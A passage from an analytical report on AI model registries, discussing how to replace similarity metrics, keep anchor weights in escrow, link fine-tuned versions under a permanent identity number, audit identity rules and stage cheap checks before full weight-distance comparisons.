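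A registry that retires LZJD could refuse new LZJD scores but keep the program, so that an investigator could check a decision from years earlier. Barker and colleagues describe a similar policy for Triple DES, under which software can still decrypt old files but cannot encrypt anything new.

### The registry may not hold enough data

To calculate a weight distance for an existing registration, a regulator needs the anchor's weights. It can't recover them from the commitment or from an LZJD digest, which doesn't record where its substrings were or which weights they encoded. In the earlier example with an LZJD of 0.2, a regulator with only a digest of the anchor couldn't tell whether the weight distance was 0.2% or 47%.

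Archivists have faced a similar problem. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) sets out an internet standard for proving that a document existed at a certain date, even after 30 years or more. An archive hashes its documents and obtains a signed timestamp for the hashes. If the signature method is about to become insecure, the archive can put a new timestamp on the old one without touching the documents. But if the hash function that covers the documents is weakening, the archive must retrieve every document and hash it again.

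Replacing LZJD with weight distance is like the second kind of renewal, because it needs the original data, which the authority never received. The claim that the framework is metric-agnostic therefore holds only if someone keeps a complete copy of every anchor, a condition the proposal doesn't state.

An appendix to the proposal extends the claim to replacing the hash function. Replacing the hash function would also require the anchor's weights and would change every AI-ID, since each one comes from the hash.

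The developer is the obvious party to keep the copy, because this costs little and keeps the weights secret. But a developer may go out of business or delete old versions. The authority could require developers to keep each anchor while its registration lasts and to prove periodically that they still have it. Gao and colleagues accept that regulators might need to visit developers' premises where enforcement is weak.

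An escrow agent, an independent company that holds the weights under agreed conditions, would protect against loss. Even a model with a trillion weights takes up only 2 TB in BF16, so storage is affordable, but every extra copy is another target for theft. Encrypting the copy reduces that risk but makes the contents harder to verify. The agent can check that the encrypted file hasn't changed, but only someone with the key can confirm that it contains the registered model. The parties should therefore confirm the contents once, when they deposit the file, and keep the key safe too.

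Another way to prepare for a weight distance is to store a different short summary at registration, using the random plus and minus signs from the norm proofs. Take the anchor (0.50, −0.20, 0.10, 0.40) and the retrained version (0.51, −0.20, 0.09, 0.40) again:

| Signs | Anchor's total | New total | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| + − + − | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| + + − + | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.0004 |

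The squared differences average 0.0002, and the square root of that, 0.0141, is the size of the change. Getting an exact answer from only two sets of signs is luck. With 1,000 sets, the typical error would be about 2% of the distance, so the estimate for a true distance of 5% would usually fall between 4.9% and 5.1%. At four bytes each, the 1,000 totals take 4 KB, the same as an LZJD digest. The registry would also store the anchor's norm and the seed that generated the signs.

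This would let the authority estimate a relative distance without the anchor's weights. But the developer must not know the signs, because it could then choose a change that didn't show up in the totals. An auditor or secure hardware would therefore have to compute the totals. The totals are also useful only for this kind of distance. If a later version had its neurons in a different order, nobody could use the totals to match the neurons before measuring the distance.

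If nobody kept the anchor or a suitable summary, the authority can either let the model stay on LZJD until the developer retires it, or fully review the current version and register that as a new anchor.

### A slightly changed model fails the exact check

The other difficulty would remain whichever metric the authority chose. An updated model within the threshold keeps its identity but fails the proof of possession, and Gao and colleagues allow platforms to disable a model that fails. If a developer changed the weights by 2%, the model would still be registered under the similarity rule but would be treated as unregistered at the next checkpoint.

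The proposal comes close to resolving this when it says that fine-tuning or pruning triggers a new hash and, "where applicable", a new registry commitment. But it doesn't explain how the new commitment would be tied to the old identity, and the new AI-ID would have no visible connection to the old one.

The registry could solve the problem with a permanent identity number and a list of approved versions under it:

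1. The developer computes the hash of the updated weights before putting them into service.
2. An auditor, secure hardware or a proof establishes the distance between the weights behind the new hash and the anchor.
3. If the distance is within the threshold, the registry adds the new hash as a linked version.
4. Checkpoints accept a model that matches any active version on the list.

An entry might then look like this:

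| Identity 1042 | Hash begins | Distance from version 1.0 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 7a3f | 0 (anchor) | Pass |
| Version 1.1 | c91e | 2.1% | Pass, linked |
| Version 1.2 | 05bd | 3.4% | Pass, linked |
| Version 1.3 | e4d8 | 6.2% | Under review |

Each version has its own AI-ID and readable label, but the number 1042 stays the same across versions and would stay the same even if the hash function changed. If version 1.1 proves faulty, the authority can retire it without affecting the others. This scheme resembles the linked identifiers of Chan, Kolt and colleagues, but adds a measured distance.

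The developer still has to file something after every update, which Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid. But a linked version needs only a new hash and evidence of the distance, not a complete review. They expect a registration to take only kilobytes, so the entries would be manageable even if a developer retrained a system every night.

### Auditing the rule that the registry really applies

Such conflicts can be hard to notice because each part of the system works as designed. *Operational Identity* (Case, July 2026) describes a method for finding them in any system of records. The auditor groups the records once by the declared rule for which ones refer to the same thing and once by how the software treats them. If the software separates two records that the declared rule puts together, the system fails the audit, with that pair as the evidence.

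The main example is a database of legal rules. It contains a rule, a version with renumbered sections and a version with one sentence reworded for clarity. Under the declared policy, a rule stays the same as long as its content does, so all three are one rule. But the software increments a counter whenever the text changes and assigns a new rule identifier to each new value. It therefore treats them as three rules, although each record is correct and the records are consistent with each other.

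Case doesn't discuss registries of AI models, but the method fits them well. Take a registered model, the same weights saved in another format, and a version fine-tuned by 2%. If the authority has declared that all three are one model, but the software issues identifiers by file hash, the audit fails in the same way. Case offers three repairs for the legal database, and each has a counterpart here:

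| Repair in the legal database | Counterpart in a model registry |
|---|---|
| Stop tying the rule's identifier to the version counter | Use a permanent identity number with linked versions |
| Declare a stricter rule and change the software to match | Declare that any retraining creates a new model, and hash the decoded weights so that a change of format doesn't |
| Declare the rule that the software already applies | Declare that any change to the file creates a new model |

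The audit doesn't choose among them. For an authority that wants to tolerate small updates, only the permanent number with linked versions would work.

Case links records in chains, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. If the registry recorded each update as a change from the previous version, the earlier problem of small steps adding up would return. Recording every update as a change from the anchor prevents this, as long as each version belongs to only one anchor.

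An auditor who can't obtain the necessary information must report "indeterminate", which Case distinguishes from a pass. Trade secrets could make this a common result for AI models. Even a pass is provisional. Suppose the registry contains two models that appear unrelated, and a developer later files a missing record showing that one is a minor update of the other. The declared rule now makes them one model while the software still treats them as two, so a system that passed the audit will now fail it, even though the software hasn't changed. Replacing the metric would also change the declared rule, so the authority would have to repeat the audit.

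The audit detects software that separates records the rule puts together, but it misses software that combines records the rule keeps apart. This is a serious gap for a regulator, because the audit would find a checkpoint that wrongly rejects an approved update but pass one that accepts a heavily retrained model as the original. An authority would need to test for wrongful acceptance separately, using models it knows should fail.

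### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The idea of a cheap first filter already has a working example in the Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool from Cisco for tracing lineage. It first compares the two models' descriptions of their architecture, which takes milliseconds. If these don't settle the question, it loads the weights and computes five measures:

- how the embeddings of different tokens relate to one another
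- how the sizes of the embeddings vary
- the weights in the normalisation layers
- how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the cosine similarity of a sample of weights in matching layers.

The tool combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and counts two models as related if they score above 0.70. Cisco tested it on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, and it misclassified four. All four involved extreme changes, such as cutting a 12-layer model to four layers and halving its width, or rebuilding the vocabulary. The tool also comes with fingerprints of about 150 base models, so a user can search for a model's likely parent without downloading every candidate.

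If the tool can't compute one of the five measures, it leaves that measure out and gives the others more weight. This is practical, but a score of 0.70 from five measures is not quite equivalent to 0.70 from three. A registry using these scores would have to record which measures went into each one.

A regulator would need to change what the early stages decide. Cisco says that identical architecture specifications can be enough to classify two models as related. That is risky even for lineage, since Cisco also notes that separately trained models often share an architecture, though the tool did correctly separate OpenLLaMA from Llama 2. It would be useless for detecting change, because a fine-tuned model normally has exactly the same architecture as its anchor. A staged check for re-registration could work like this:

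| Stage | What can end the check early |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | A match with an active version: accept |
| Tensor names and shapes | Missing or extra layers: send for review |
| Stored totals with random signs | An estimate far above the threshold: send for review |
| Full weight distance | Within the threshold: register a linked version. Above it: send for review |

A model can be approved early only if its hash matches. The middle stages can send a model for review but can't approve it, so an error there delays the process without letting a changed model pass. The authority could also replace one stage without changing the others, if it still had the data the new stage needed.

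LZJD would add little to this sequence because neither a high nor a low score could end the check. It would still help an inspector recognise a change of file format.
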